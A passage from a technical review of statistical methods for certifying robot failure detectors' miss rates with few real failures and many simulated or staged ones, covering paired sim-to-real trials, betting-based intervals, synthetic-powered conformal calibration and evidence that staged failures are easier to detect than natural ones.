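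The approximation can be seriously misleading when the detector is very good. Suppose none of the 400 pairs contains a missed failure, real or simulated. Every difference is then zero, and so is the estimated variance of the correction. If the large simulation has a missed-failure rate of 0.1%, the formula gives A = 0.1% with almost no uncertainty. But the detector could still miss real failures of a kind that never occurs in the simulator. Even if 0.75% of real rollouts were such failures, which is a miss rate of 7.5% when B is 10%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 400 trials.

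The team needs as many real trials to rule out failures of this kind as it would without a simulator. If it sees no missed failures in n real rollouts, it can be 95% confident that A is at most about 3/n. The simulated half of each pair can't lower this limit, because any remaining missed failures could all be ones that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Pairing therefore helps least when a team wants to certify a very low miss rate.

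### Which simulated scenes qualify

The large simulation has to use scenes from the same distribution as the real trials, which rules out most collections of staged failures. Suppose the team in the example runs out of ordinary scenes to simulate and uses deliberately cluttered ones instead. In those scenes, the simulated robot fails 30% of the time and the detector misses 1.5% of all rollouts. The corrections from the pairs are still 0.25 and 1 percentage points, so the team calculates A = 1.75% and B = 31%, and reports a miss rate of under 6% instead of 14%. The 400 pairs can't correct this error because they measure how the simulator differs from reality in ordinary scenes, not how cluttered scenes differ from ordinary ones.

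The team could run the paired trials in cluttered scenes too. The estimate would then be unbiased again, but it would describe the physical robot's miss rate in clutter, not in ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the team would need to know how often clutter occurs there, so that it could apply the likelihood-ratio weights described earlier to both terms of the formula.

The condition applies to the scenes, which bias the result if they are unrepresentative, and not to what happens inside the simulator. A team could make the simulated gripper open at random in every tenth run, provided it did so in the same way in the paired and the additional simulations. These artificial drops would add equally to both E[f] terms and cancel. But they would be unrelated to the real robot's drops, so they would lower the correlation and make the estimate less precise.

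SureSim assumes that the paired objects and the additional simulated ones come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took the additional objects from RoboCASA, a public collection of 3D models, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. They removed models, such as plates, that were unlike their own objects, and they write that the simulated scores for the two sets look qualitatively similar. But in the experiment with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones, so the formula turns an average real score of 0.825 into an estimate of about 0.78. Chance may account for some of this difference. If the additional objects are harder to pick up, though, the estimate is almost five percentage points too low, and more simulations would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

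Any team can do the same with no extra work, because the comparison needs only simulated results. To get suitable scenes for a detector, the team could photograph the robot's workplace at random times and reconstruct those scenes in simulation, without running the physical robot in each one.

### Betting on real outcomes

Paired trials require someone to reconstruct every real scene, which may be impossible for tasks without a good simulator. Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, do without pairs. They start with a bank of simulators, each of which supplies a predicted average and variance for the robot's score. The method then repeats four steps:

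1. Combine the simulators' predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted the real scores well so far.
2. Bet on whether the next real score will be above or below the current estimate. The bet is larger if the combined prediction is far from the estimate and has a low variance.
3. Run one real trial. An imaginary gambler's wealth grows if the bet was right and shrinks if it was wrong.
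4. Update the estimate, which is an average of the real scores weighted by the size of the bets.

Simulated scores affect the average only by determining how much each real score counts. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted average has a lower expected squared error than the plain average if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of any bias they introduce. The weights can introduce bias because the bets shrink as the estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, so the estimate tends to stay near that prediction even if the prediction is wrong. Growing wealth is evidence that the bets are informative, but it does not give the probability that the estimate has improved.

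A test of the method used a small robot arm to move a bucket to a target about 10 cm away, and measured how far from the target the bucket landed. The average over 119 real trials served as the true value. The banks contained only mathematical distributions unrelated to the robot. Over windows of 30 consecutive trials, most banks gave a more accurate estimate than the plain average, especially in later trials, but a bank skewed towards one end of the scale did not help. The 90 windows overlapped heavily and came from the same 119 trials that defined the true value, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments.

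This method gives an estimate without a confidence interval, so it can't guarantee a miss rate. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) adds an interval by having a gambler bet against each possible value of the true average, starting each time with a wealth of 1. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method discards every value for which the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. The gambler uses simulators only to help choose the stakes, so a bad simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid. The interval also stays valid if the team checks it after every trial and stops whenever it likes.

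Chen and Weng tested this on synthetic data, a humanoid robot following movement commands, a four-legged robot pushed by a pendulum, and recorded trials of a wheeled robot with an arm. On average, their intervals were about 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. These averages leave out SureSim, which applied to only one of the tasks. With at most ten trials, the reduction was only 10%. The experiments covered quantities such as tracking error and success rate, not a failure detector's errors.

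The method can be adapted to a miss rate by betting on U − rV, the quantity from the direct test above. This quantity is zero in every successful rollout, so the gambler's wealth changes only when the real robot fails, whatever the stake. Suppose the gambler wants to reject a miss rate of 5% and is sure that the detector catches every failure. The largest fair bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/0.95 for each failure caught and reduces it to zero for a miss. For wealth to reach 20, the detector must catch 59 real failures in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 1/20.

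A fixed threshold also requires 59 failures, without any simulator. Simulators can help the gambler decide to bet boldly from the start, but even perfect advice can't reduce the number below 59. The advantage of betting for a detector is that the team can check the bound after each failure, without deciding in advance how many to collect. Checking an ordinary confidence interval this way would invalidate it.

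## Setting the alarm threshold from a few real failures and many synthetic ones

Paired trials and betting measure the miss rate of a detector whose threshold is already fixed. A team still building its detector has to choose a threshold that guarantees a given miss rate. Suppose it has 15 real failures and wants to miss at most 5%. The rank rule needs 19 failures to guarantee that. With 15, the team could set the threshold at the lowest score, which guarantees a miss rate of at most 1 in 16, or 6.25%. Getting down to 5% would mean false alarms in at least a fifth of successful rollouts, by a limit that Luo and colleagues proved for rank-based warning systems.

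*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) adds a large synthetic calibration set to a small real one. The method, SPI, makes no assumption about how similar the two sets are.

### Mapping real scores onto staged ones

SPI produces prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the true label with a chosen probability. A failure detector has two labels, success and failure, and can raise an alarm whenever the list includes "failure". With m real failures, N staged ones and a tolerated miss rate ε, the method then works as follows:

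1. Sort the staged scores upwards. The cutoff is the staged score at rank ε(N + 1), rounded down.
2. For each rank from 1 to m + 1, compute a window of positions among the staged scores. If real and staged scores had the same distribution, the real score with that rank would land in its window with a probability of at least 1 − β.
3. Rank the new rollout's score among the m real ones, and move it to a staged score in the window for that rank. A score outside the window goes to the nearer end, and a score inside it goes to the next staged score at or above it.
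4. Raise an alarm if the resulting staged score is at or above the cutoff.

The user sets ε and β. A small β makes the windows wide, which gives the staged failures more influence over the threshold.

### Two theorems

The first theorem covers staged scores that are close to real ones. It assumes that the real failures are exchangeable with the new one and that the staged scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The miss rate is then between

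ε − β − d − 1/(N + 1) and ε + β + d.

Here d measures how far apart the distributions of real and staged scores are. For each rank r from 1 to m + 1, the r-th lowest of m + 1 independent real scores has one distribution, and the r-th lowest of m + 1 independent staged scores has another. d is the total variation distance between these two distributions, averaged over all ranks. If real and staged scores have the same distribution, d is zero.

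The second theorem holds for any staged failures, provided their scores have no ties. The new failure is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks, and the detector can miss it only if the window for its rank extends below the cutoff. The miss rate is therefore at most the share of ranks whose windows extend below the cutoff, and at least the share whose windows lie entirely below it.

This theorem allows the staged failures to depend on the real ones. A team can look at its 15 real failures, adjust the simulator until it reproduces them, and calibrate with the same 15. Doing the same with prediction-powered inference would invalidate the result.

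The theorems as stated cover new cases of any label, but a detector needs a guarantee for failures specifically. Bashari and colleagues also describe a version that runs the procedure separately for each label. For the label "failure", it uses only real and staged failures. The miss rate is the probability that the set wrongly omits "failure", so the bounds of the second theorem apply to it directly. Because the calculation doesn't use successes, it doesn't limit false alarms.

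### Fifteen real failures and 1,000 staged ones

Bashari and colleagues use β = 0.4 in their experiments. With that value and m = 15, N = 1,000 and ε = 5%, the cutoff is the 50th-lowest staged score. The window for the lowest real score runs from the 13th-lowest staged score to the 96th, and the window for the second-lowest real score runs from the 51st to the 176th.

If even one of the 15 real failures scores lower than the new failure, the new one has rank 2 or higher. Its window starts above the cutoff, so the detector raises an alarm. A miss is possible only if the new failure scores lowest of all 16, which has a probability of 1/16. In that case, the staged failures decide. The whole procedure reduces to a threshold at the lower of two scores, the lowest real one and the 49th-lowest staged one. (It is the 49th because the method moves a score between the 49th and 50th up to the 50th,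 which is the cutoff.)

| Threshold | Guaranteed miss rate | Average miss rate if staged failures match real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest real score | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 49th-lowest staged score | None | 4.9% |
| SPI: the lower of the two | 6.25% | 3.4% |

Staged failures that match real ones also make the threshold more reliable. With only the 15 real failures, the true miss rate exceeds 10% for about one calibration set in five (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). A thousand staged failures distributed like real ones would almost certainly include enough low-scoring ones to lower the threshold in those cases.

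If the staged failures are too easy to detect, their 49th-lowest score is high, so the threshold stays at the lowest real score and the guarantee is 6.25%, the same as without them. If the staged failures are too hard to detect, the threshold may fall so low that most successes set off an alarm.

SPI gives a usable threshold, whereas the rank rule at 5% would raise an alarm on every rollout. However, this improvement comes entirely from accepting a worst-case miss rate of 6.25%, which the team could do without any staged failures. In this example, the staged failures can only lower the threshold, which catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

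### What β trades away

With a smaller β, the staged failures can also raise the threshold above the lowest real score:

| β | Highest possible threshold | Average miss rate if staged failures match | First theorem's limit if they match | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Lowest real score | 3.4% | 45% | 6.25% |
| 0.1 | Second-lowest | 4.6% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | Fourth-lowest | 4.9% | 6% | 25% |

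At β = 0.01, the staged failures can raise the threshold above the three lowest real scores. This is useful if those three scores are unusually low, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. But if the staged failures are easier to detect than real ones, the detector will miss up to a quarter of real failures on average.

The first theorem gives a weak guarantee at β = 0.4, where it allows a miss rate of 45% even for perfect staged failures. Bashari and colleagues explain that the β term covers an extreme case in which every score falls outside its window.

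SPI also includes a procedure for choosing β. The user sets an acceptable worst case, and the procedure increases β in small steps until the second theorem guarantees that worst case. This is safer than keeping β at 0.4, because the worst case does not always improve with more real failures. With 19 real failures and β = 0.4, the highest possible threshold is the second-lowest real score, so the worst case is 10%. The rank rule guarantees 5% with the same failures, and SPI matches this only if β is at least about 0.53.

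### Experiments on images

None of the experiments involved robots. In the main one, Bashari and colleagues used CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text, to classify photographs from 30 categories. For each category they had 15 real photographs for calibration, 1,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion and 500 real photographs for testing. They repeated the experiment 100 times with β = 0.4.

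At a target omission rate of 5%, calibrating on real photographs alone produced sets containing all 30 labels, the equivalent of an alarm on every rollout. Calibrating on generated images alone produced small sets, but they omitted the correct label for 43% of Siberian huskies and over 99% of admiral butterflies. With SPI, the sets contained three to seven labels on average, and the omission rate was at most 6.4% in every category, within sampling error of the 6.25% bound.

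It is fairer to compare the SPI sets for the 5% target with the sets from real photographs alone at a 10% target. With 15 photographs, the rank rule at 10% uses the most extreme real score, as it would at 6.25%. These real-only sets omitted the correct label 5% to 7% of the time and were slightly smaller than the SPI sets in all 30 categories. This confirms that SPI's smaller sets at 5% came from the looser guarantee, not from the generated images.

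When Bashari and colleagues set SPI's own target to 10%, the generated images did shrink the sets, and the worst-case omission rate was 18.75%. For juncos, a kind of bird, the average set shrank from 2.7 labels with real photographs alone to 1.7, and SPI omitted the right label 10% of the time, as targeted. For huskies, whose generated images were misleading, the average set shrank from 4.0 labels to 2.4, but the omission rate rose from 6% to 20%. A user would not know whether a given class was like the juncos or the huskies.

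Another experiment predicted medical spending, using 15 people per age group from a recent survey as the real data and 1,000 from an earlier survey as the synthetic data. The two surveys were similar, and SPI's intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended.

### A simpler version with an explicit limit

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, replace the windows with three runs of an ordinary calibration method. To set an alarm threshold, their method, GESPI, would apply the rank rule to

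- the real failures, at the target ε,
- the real failures again, at a looser level ε + a, and
- the real and staged failures together, at ε.

GESPI uses the threshold from the third run unless it falls outside the range between the other two thresholds, in which case it uses the nearer of those two. The user chooses a, the largest increase in the miss rate they would accept if the staged failures turn out to be poor substitutes for real ones.

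For the version that uses only the upper limit, the miss rate is at most

ε + min(a, D),

where D is how much the pooled threshold's miss rate would change if further real failures replaced the staged ones. With 15 real failures and a 5% target, a has to be at least 1.25 percentage points, because any stricter limit still requires an alarm on every rollout. At 1.25 points, GESPI uses nearly the same threshold as SPI and has the same worst case of 6.25%. But its theorem also guarantees 5% if the staged failures match real ones, which is much more informative than SPI's 45%.

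In their image experiments, a threshold set on 15 real photographs of magpies, with a looser target of 7%, had an omission rate as high as 40% for some draws of the 15. GESPI's rate stayed close to 5% and varied much less. Huskies generated by another program, FLUX, looked convincing, but a threshold set on them alone included the right label only about 60% of the time, against a target of 95%. A team therefore can't tell whether simulated failures are suitable for calibration just by watching the videos.

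GESPI also works for average losses, such as the share of a protein's building blocks whose predicted position is badly wrong. Bashari and colleagues limited this share by withholding uncertain parts of each prediction. They calibrated on ten proteins with known structures. For one protein, calibration on real data alone withheld the whole prediction, while GESPI withheld 86%. GESPI's error was about 7%, compared with a target of 5% and a limit of 10% on average.

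### Risk control with unlabelled real data

*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) instead combines a small labelled set with a large set of real, unlabelled data, using a model to predict the missing labels. The method begins at the most cautious setting and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it estimates the error rate from the predicted labels, corrects the estimate with the labelled cases, and computes an upper confidence limit. It stops before this limit exceeds the tolerated rate. The result holds with a chosen confidence for the particular calibration set, which is stronger than SPI's guarantee, which holds only on average.

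As with SureSim, the unlabelled inputs must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which generally rules out staged failures. Bashari and colleagues point out that these methods also cannot guarantee anything for a single label, such as "failure", because nobody knows which unlabelled cases have that label.

One way around this is to use U − εV from the earlier direct test of the miss rate, since it is defined for every rollout. The version of the method for general losses can test at each threshold whether the average of U − εV is at most zero. The team would need many recordings of ordinary rollouts and a model that predicts which ones failed.

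The gain from unlabelled rollouts may be small. Einbinder and colleagues' version for errors that either occur or don't adds two upper limits, one on the error rate according to the guessed labels and one on the rate of errors that the guesses overlook. Suppose a team labels 400 ordinary rollouts and finds two missed failures at a certain threshold, both of which the model also identifies. In 20,000 unlabelled rollouts, the model identifies missed failures in 0.5%. At 90% confidence overall, split as 99% for the first limit and 91% for the second, the limits are 0.63% and 0.60%, so missed failures make up at most 1.2% of all rollouts. The 400 labelled rollouts alone give a limit of 1.3%. If the model had overlooked one of the two missed failures, the combined limit would be 1.6%, higher than without the unlabelled rollouts.

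Einbinder and colleagues tested their method on photographs and film reviews, not robots. For the photographs, they required 90% confidence that the error rate would be at most 15%. With 130 labelled images, a version based on the normal approximation exceeded that rate in 18% of runs, more than the 10% allowed. The versions with exact finite-sample guarantees stayed within the 10%. Treating guessed labels as correct led to too many errors.

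Later methods also change which real data are needed, but they still need some. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses synthetic labels to learn how uncertainty varies between inputs, then sets the final threshold on a separate set of trusted labels. This could improve a detector's score, but setting the threshold would still require 19 real failures for a 5% guarantee. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) deals with outcomes that nobody could observe, such as how an untreated patient would have responded to treatment. Similarly, when an operator interrupts a rollout, nobody observes how it would have ended. The method can use a labelling model of any quality, but it requires a known or estimated probability of treatment, which here corresponds to the probability that the operator lets the robot continue.

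*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses only synthetic data for the task of interest and uses earlier tasks to estimate the gap between synthetic and real data. A team could apply this method to a new task with no real failures, but would need real data from many earlier tasks that are exchangeable with the new one.

### Whether the worst case is too loose

SPI and GESPI are meant for teams with few real failures, but these are the teams for which the unconditional bound is weakest. The table gives SPI's results for a 5% target, 1,000 staged failures and β = 0.4:

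| Real failures | Worst case | Average miss rate if staged failures match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| 9 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 6.25% | 3.4% |

In each row, the worst case is the miss rate that the lowest real score would guarantee without any staged failures. A better algorithm can't improve on this, because a guarantee that holds for all staged failures must also hold for useless ones, which effectively leave a team with only its real failures. By Luo and colleagues' limit, a 5% miss-rate guarantee from five real failures requires false alarms in at least 70% of successful rollouts.

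Defenders of these methods can reply that the worst case may be unlikely. A team with five real failures still has to set a threshold, and using the lowest of the five scores is very unreliable. With that threshold, the true miss rate exceeds 20% for about one in three sets of five failures. Staged failures that are even roughly right will often correct an unlucky draw, and ones that are too easy don't worsen the bound in the table. Bashari and colleagues recommend choosing ε for the case in which the synthetic data are good and treating the worst case as a backstop.

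This is a good argument for using SPI or GESPI to choose a threshold, but it does not justify quoting the 5% target as the detector's guaranteed miss rate. With five real failures, the team can guarantee a miss rate of at most 16.7%. Any lower figure depends on how closely the scores of its staged failures match those of real ones.

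## Whether staged failures are as hard to detect as natural ones

Teams that calibrate on staged failures without adjustment assume that a detector scores staged and real failures about the same. Those who trust only real failures suspect that staged ones are easier to detect. If they are, a threshold set on staged failures is too high for real ones, and the certified miss rate is lower than the actual rate. Some studies test this by comparing induced failures with natural ones, and others by comparing simulated failures with physical ones.

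### One detector, 90 natural failures and 230 induced ones

The most direct evidence comes from the surgical robot study by Huang and colleagues. It covers four tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post with a simulated robot, and pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt with a physical one. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on 100 or 250 demonstrations by one operator.

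The detector learned from successful demonstrations what a camera should show next. It takes four earlier images and the four movements commanded since then, and gives a high score if the newest image is unlikely to follow from them. Its thresholds come from 19 successful rollouts per task, so neither its training nor its thresholds used the staged failures.

The 230 induced failures, which the study compares with 90 natural ones, come from several kinds of intervention:

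- **Gripper and arm:** The researchers forced the gripper open, added a sideways drift to the arm's movements, or changed how far the arm moved in response to a command.
- **Objects:** They gave a needle or ring a velocity so that it slipped, started the needle in an unusual place, held the tissue down, moved the tissue or shunt, or put a stray needle in the scene.
- **Cameras:** They drew blood droplets over the images and blurred them, or repeated old frames as if the camera had frozen.

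From the wrist camera, the detector caught 87.8% of natural failures and 98.7% of induced ones. From the fixed camera, it caught 20.0% and 56.5%.

Using only the wrist camera, the detector missed three of the 230 induced failures. A team with only those failures to test on could state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 3.3%. But the detector missed 11 of the 90 natural failures, or 12.2%. If its true miss rate on natural failures were 3.3%, the chance of 11 or more misses in 90 would be less than one in a thousand. Both calculations treat the failures as independent draws.

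If the team had used the induced failures to set the threshold in the ring task, the alarm would have missed at least 17.5% of the natural failures, despite a nominal guarantee of 5%. There were 80 induced failures, so for a 5% miss rate the rank rule would choose the fourth-lowest score as the threshold. That score is higher than the existing threshold, because only one induced failure scored too low to set off an alarm there. The existing threshold already missed 7 of the 40 natural failures, and a higher one would miss at least as many.

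### Why the natural failures were harder

The natural and induced failures differed in kind as well as in cause. Huang and colleagues sort all failures into four categories, and adding up their counts for the wrist camera gives this breakdown:

| Kind of failure | Natural failures caught | Induced failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure or lost grasp | 58 of 60 | 29 of 30 |
| Wrong position | 21 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
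| Disturbance in the scene | – | 79 of 80 |
| Sensing or movement fault | – | 99 of 100 |

The detector caught 96.7% of grasp failures in both the natural and induced groups. Nine of the 11 natural failures it missed were misalignments, in which the robot brought the ring or shunt to slightly the wrong place. The 20 induced failures in the same category all began with the needle in an unusual position. Nobody induced a misalignment, so the study can't show whether an induced one would be easier to detect.

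The delay before an alarm follows a similar pattern. Weighted by the number of detected failures, the average delay was about 1.5 seconds for natural failures and 0.8 seconds for induced ones. But the average delay for needle drops was 0.44 seconds, whether the policy dropped the needle or the researchers caused it to slip. Unusual starting positions, which were induced, had the longest average delay, at 3.4 seconds.

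These comparisons suggest that much of the gap came from which failures the researchers induced, and less of it from inducing them. The evidence is limited, because detecting 29 of 30 failures is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. The fixed camera view adds little, because from it the detector missed every grasp failure in the ring task, natural or induced.

Three features of the study also affect the size of the gap. First, the researchers collected a set number of failures of each kind, 20 in simulation and 10 on the physical robot, regardless of how often each kind occurred, so the 12.2% is not the miss rate for the policy's natural mix of failures. Second, an alarm counted only if the score was above the threshold at or after the onset of the failure. The simulated induced failures kept their original onset labels, while three annotators timed the others. A natural failure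 therefore counted as missed if the score was above the threshold only before the onset the annotators marked. Third, the breakdown comes from one trained version of the detector, which detected 95.6% of all failures. The average over four versions was 93.4%.

The study is also mostly a simulation study. Its counts imply the following split between simulation and the physical robot:

| Failures | Caught, wrist camera | Caught, fixed camera |
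|---|---|---|
| Natural, simulated | 71 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Natural, physical | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Induced, simulated | 159 of 160 | 73 of 160 |
| Induced, physical | 68 of 70 | 57 of 70 |

The gap between natural and induced failures appears within simulation alone, so differences between simulated and physical images cannot explain it. The physical robot had only ten natural failures, too few to establish a gap there. The table also can't show whether simulated failures are easier to detect than physical ones, because no task took place in both settings. For instance, the fixed camera caught a larger share of the physical failures than of the simulated ones, but it may have had a better view of the physical tasks.

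### Other detectors on the same failures

Huang and colleagues ran several other detectors on the same rollouts, with thresholds from the same 19 successes per task. The difference between natural and induced failures depended heavily on the detector:

| Failure score | Natural caught | Induced caught |
|---|---|---|
| Main score, wrist camera | 88% | 99% |
| Main score without the commanded movements, wrist camera | 81% | 84% |
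| Unusual observations, wrist camera (adapted from FAIL-Detect) | 58% | 63% |
| Scatter of the policy's proposed actions (adapted from FIPER) | 53% | 20% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 53% | 24% |

The last two scores depend on the policy's actions, and both caught a larger share of the natural failures than of the induced ones. One explanation is that a policy is often uncertain before it makes its own mistake but may remain confident after someone knocks its needle loose. However, the reversal comes entirely from the needle task, where the scatter score caught 39 of 40 natural failures and 20 of 80 induced ones. In the other three tasks combined, it caught 18% of natural failures and 17% of induced ones.

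Calibrating the scatter score on induced failures would probably set the threshold too low in the needle task, resulting in more false alarms but few missed natural failures. So one can't assume that staged failures are always easier to detect, and a correction measured with one detector may have the wrong sign for another.

The second row of the table points to a different cause. When the detector was also told which movements the policy had commanded, it caught 33 more of the 230 induced failures but only 6 more of the 90 natural ones. Most of the additional induced failures it caught came from interventions that break the link between command and result. When the researchers changed how the arm responded to commands, the detector caught 11 of 20 failures without the command information and all 20 with it. When they froze the cameras, it caught 2 of 10 without the information and 9 of 10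 with it.

In a staged set full of overridden commands, the arm doesn't do what the policy commands, which gives this detector a cue that many natural failures lack. When a policy moves a ring to the wrong place, for example, the arm follows its commands exactly. Some robots do develop faulty motors or frozen cameras, and a detector should notice those too.

### Simulated and physical versions of one fault

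Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026), in *FactoryNet*, compare simulated faults with physical ones, using a dataset of industrial robot recordings. The researchers induced all of the faults in this comparison, some in simulation and others in the laboratory.

Their closest comparison used a UR3, a small robot arm, carrying a 1.2 kg box instead of the usual 0.6 kg one. The arm's controller assumed 1.5 kg in both cases. The researchers trained a classifier on either simulated or physical recordings and tested it on physical recordings from a single session, with 109 normal runs and 99 heavy-box runs. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

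| Training data | Using tracking error | Using motor current |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation before calibration | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Simulation after calibration | 0.59–0.79 | 0.90–0.99 |
| Physical robot | 0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |

"Calibration" here means adjusting the simulator, not choosing an alarm threshold. The researchers matched the weight of the boxes, when the extra weight took effect, the controller's compensation for the load and small delays in the joints. They also reproduced the irregular timing of the physical robot's data logger. Without this timing, the area for tracking error, the difference between the commanded and measured positions of the joints, was between 0.59 and 0.67. With the most detailed timing model and 400 simulated faults, it was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.85. The interval for physical training data was clearly higher, at 0.91 to 0.97.

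Motor current transferred much better, since a heavier box requires more current both in the simulator and on the robot. A simulator could therefore be realistic enough for a detector that uses motor current but too crude for one that uses tracking error or camera images.

Simulation without calibration was nearly useless for detecting faults on physical robots. Across ten combinations of simulated training data, test robot and signals, the areas ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, and every interval given included the chance level of 0.5. The calibrated simulator also didn't help with a payload fault on another robot, a KUKA KR10, where the areas were 0.52 for tracking error and 0.42 for current. That test was weak because the faulty runs were also slower than the normal ones.

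Petersen and colleagues call the UR3 result a case study. They adjusted the simulator using physical recordings of the heavy-box fault, which a team with few real failures could not easily do.

These results concern training, and a detector can transfer well in training even when its threshold does not. The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. If every score on the physical robot is 0.2 lower than in simulation, for both successes and failures, the area stays the same, but a threshold set on simulated failures is 0.2 too high and may miss many real ones. A threshold can also be adequate when transfer in training is poor.

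To calibrate with simulated failures, a team would usually run a finished detector on them. *FactoryNet* includes one such test, in which a classifier trained on physical faults had an area under the ROC curve of 0.335 on simulated UR3 runs. This means it usually scored simulated faults lower than simulated normal runs. A threshold based on such scores would have little to do with how the classifier behaves on the physical robot. The simulator was uncalibrated, and the paper does not report miss rates at a fixed threshold.

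### Missing noise

A simulator can make failures easier to detect by leaving out the noise that would hide them. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied failures that a robot's own check reports as successes, such as a peg that looks inserted but is not. Bedi simulated ALOHA, a two-armed robot, in two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg.

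Bedi varied the position, angle and friction of the objects, and a scripted controller attempted each task. For each task, he kept 500 attempts that the robot's check had accepted. The simulator's record of where the objects ended up showed that 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the insertions had failed. One detector used only the speeds of the arm joints, and another used the position and size of the object in the final camera image.

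| Task | Failures caught from joint speeds | Failures caught from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

The excellent result for joint speeds in the cube task depends on tiny differences. Over the first 100 time steps, one measure of joint speed averaged 0.8598 in genuine successes and 0.8608 in failures, a difference of about one part in a thousand. The typical variation within each group was about as small, because the simulator had no sensor noise and repeated movements almost exactly.

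If the readings on a physical robot added random variation of 0.01 to this measure, the difference between failures and successes would be only a tenth of that variation. If the values were normally distributed, the measure would then rank a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 53% of the time, compared with 76% in the simulator. Bedi concludes that the detection rates from joint speeds are optimistic upper limits.

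Part of the signal is less sensitive to noise. In the next 100 steps, the averages differed by about 4%, and with the same amount of noise, that difference would be around 0.6 times the variation. Bedi did not repeat the test with noise or on a physical robot, so the actual loss of signal is unknown. The experiment also used a single random seed and no learned policies.

Leaving noise out of a simulation can also make a threshold unreliable, even when the average scores are right. Suppose simulated failures have normally distributed scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.84 misses 5% of them. If sensor noise on the physical robot adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to the scores, the mean is still 1, but the same threshold misses 37% of real failures.

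Many detectors use the highest score in a rollout, which noise tends to raise. Physical conditions can also raise scores throughout a run. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small self-driving car with its simulated twin, both steered by the same neural network, and found that the network's uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car. It suggests changing light, image noise and mechanical delays as possible reasons. If uncertainty were used as the failure score, a threshold set in the simulator would tend to cause more false alarms on the physical car. It might also catch more failures, but the paper compared uncertainty during driving in general, not the scores of failures.

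### Traces of the intervention

Staging can leave a sign in the data that is unrelated to the failure itself. A detector trained on staged failures may learn to recognise this sign. If the staged failures in the calibration set have the same sign, the detector gives them high scores, which leads to a high threshold, and natural failures without the sign go undetected.

*FactoryNet* shows how easily such signs arise, even on a physical robot. In the UR3 session with the heavy box, the time the robot spent opening and closing its gripper perfectly separated faulty runs from normal ones. The researchers removed those parts of the recordings from their main test, after which the scores were almost unrelated to gripper timing, but they could not fully rule out other differences in how they recorded the two groups. On the KR10, the recording date alone predicted whether a run contained a fault,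 with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, because the team had recorded most faults on different days from the normal runs.

A classifier that recognizes recording dates instead of faults would still do well on test data from the same sessions. On the UR3, classifiers that used tracking error and motor current had areas under the curve of 0.85 to 0.90 when the training and test data came from one session with the same types of fault. When the training data came from another session with different types of fault, the areas for the same test session were 0.41 to 0.53. Part of that drop may reflect real differences between the faults rather than recording conditions.

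Bedi found a subtler trace in the peg task. The scripted controller receives the peg's true position and steers towards it, so a displaced peg changes the arm's path from the start. Larger displacements also make failure more likely, so the detector can predict failure partly from the arm's response to the displacement. A learned policy that relies on camera images might respond differently, which would make this cue weaker or absent.

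The recordings in which Pacaud and colleagues replaced the final image with the first contain an even plainer cue, because the two images are identical. On a physical robot, two photographs of an unchanged scene still differ slightly, and the arm has usually moved, so a detector could recognise the altered examples just by comparing the images. Their model caught 96% of failures in which nothing had changed, the highest rate for any kind of failed action, though it's unclear how much the copied images contributed. It caught only 61% of failures in which an object ended up in the wrong place or state. As in the surgical study, the failures hardest to detect were those in which the robot finished a plausible movement with a slightly wrong result.

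The training experiments in the same study show that tests on staged failures can overstate how much training helps with natural ones. Training on simulated failures alone raised accuracy on new simulated examples from 65% to 82%, and training on altered real recordings alone raised accuracy on new altered recordings from 69% to 86%. Neither raised accuracy on UR5-Fail, the test set with a policy's own failures on a physical arm.

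Accuracy on UR5-Fail rose only with both kinds of training data. Mixing two staging methods may have made it harder for the model to rely on the traces of either one, although the larger amount of data could also explain the gain. On executed actions, the detector that Pacaud and colleagues trained this way still had higher accuracy on physical failures that people produced by remote control (86%) than on the policy's own failures (77%). The two test sets differ in tasks, camera views and possibly the share of successes, so this is only weak evidence that the policy's failures were harder to detect.

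Selecting which staged failures to keep can also leave traces. For example, the filter that Santhosh and colleagues apply to their generated clips can remove those with unclear outcomes. This is sensible for training data, where wrong labels do harm, but in a calibration set it could remove the failures that are hardest to see and leave the threshold too high to detect similar failures on the robot.

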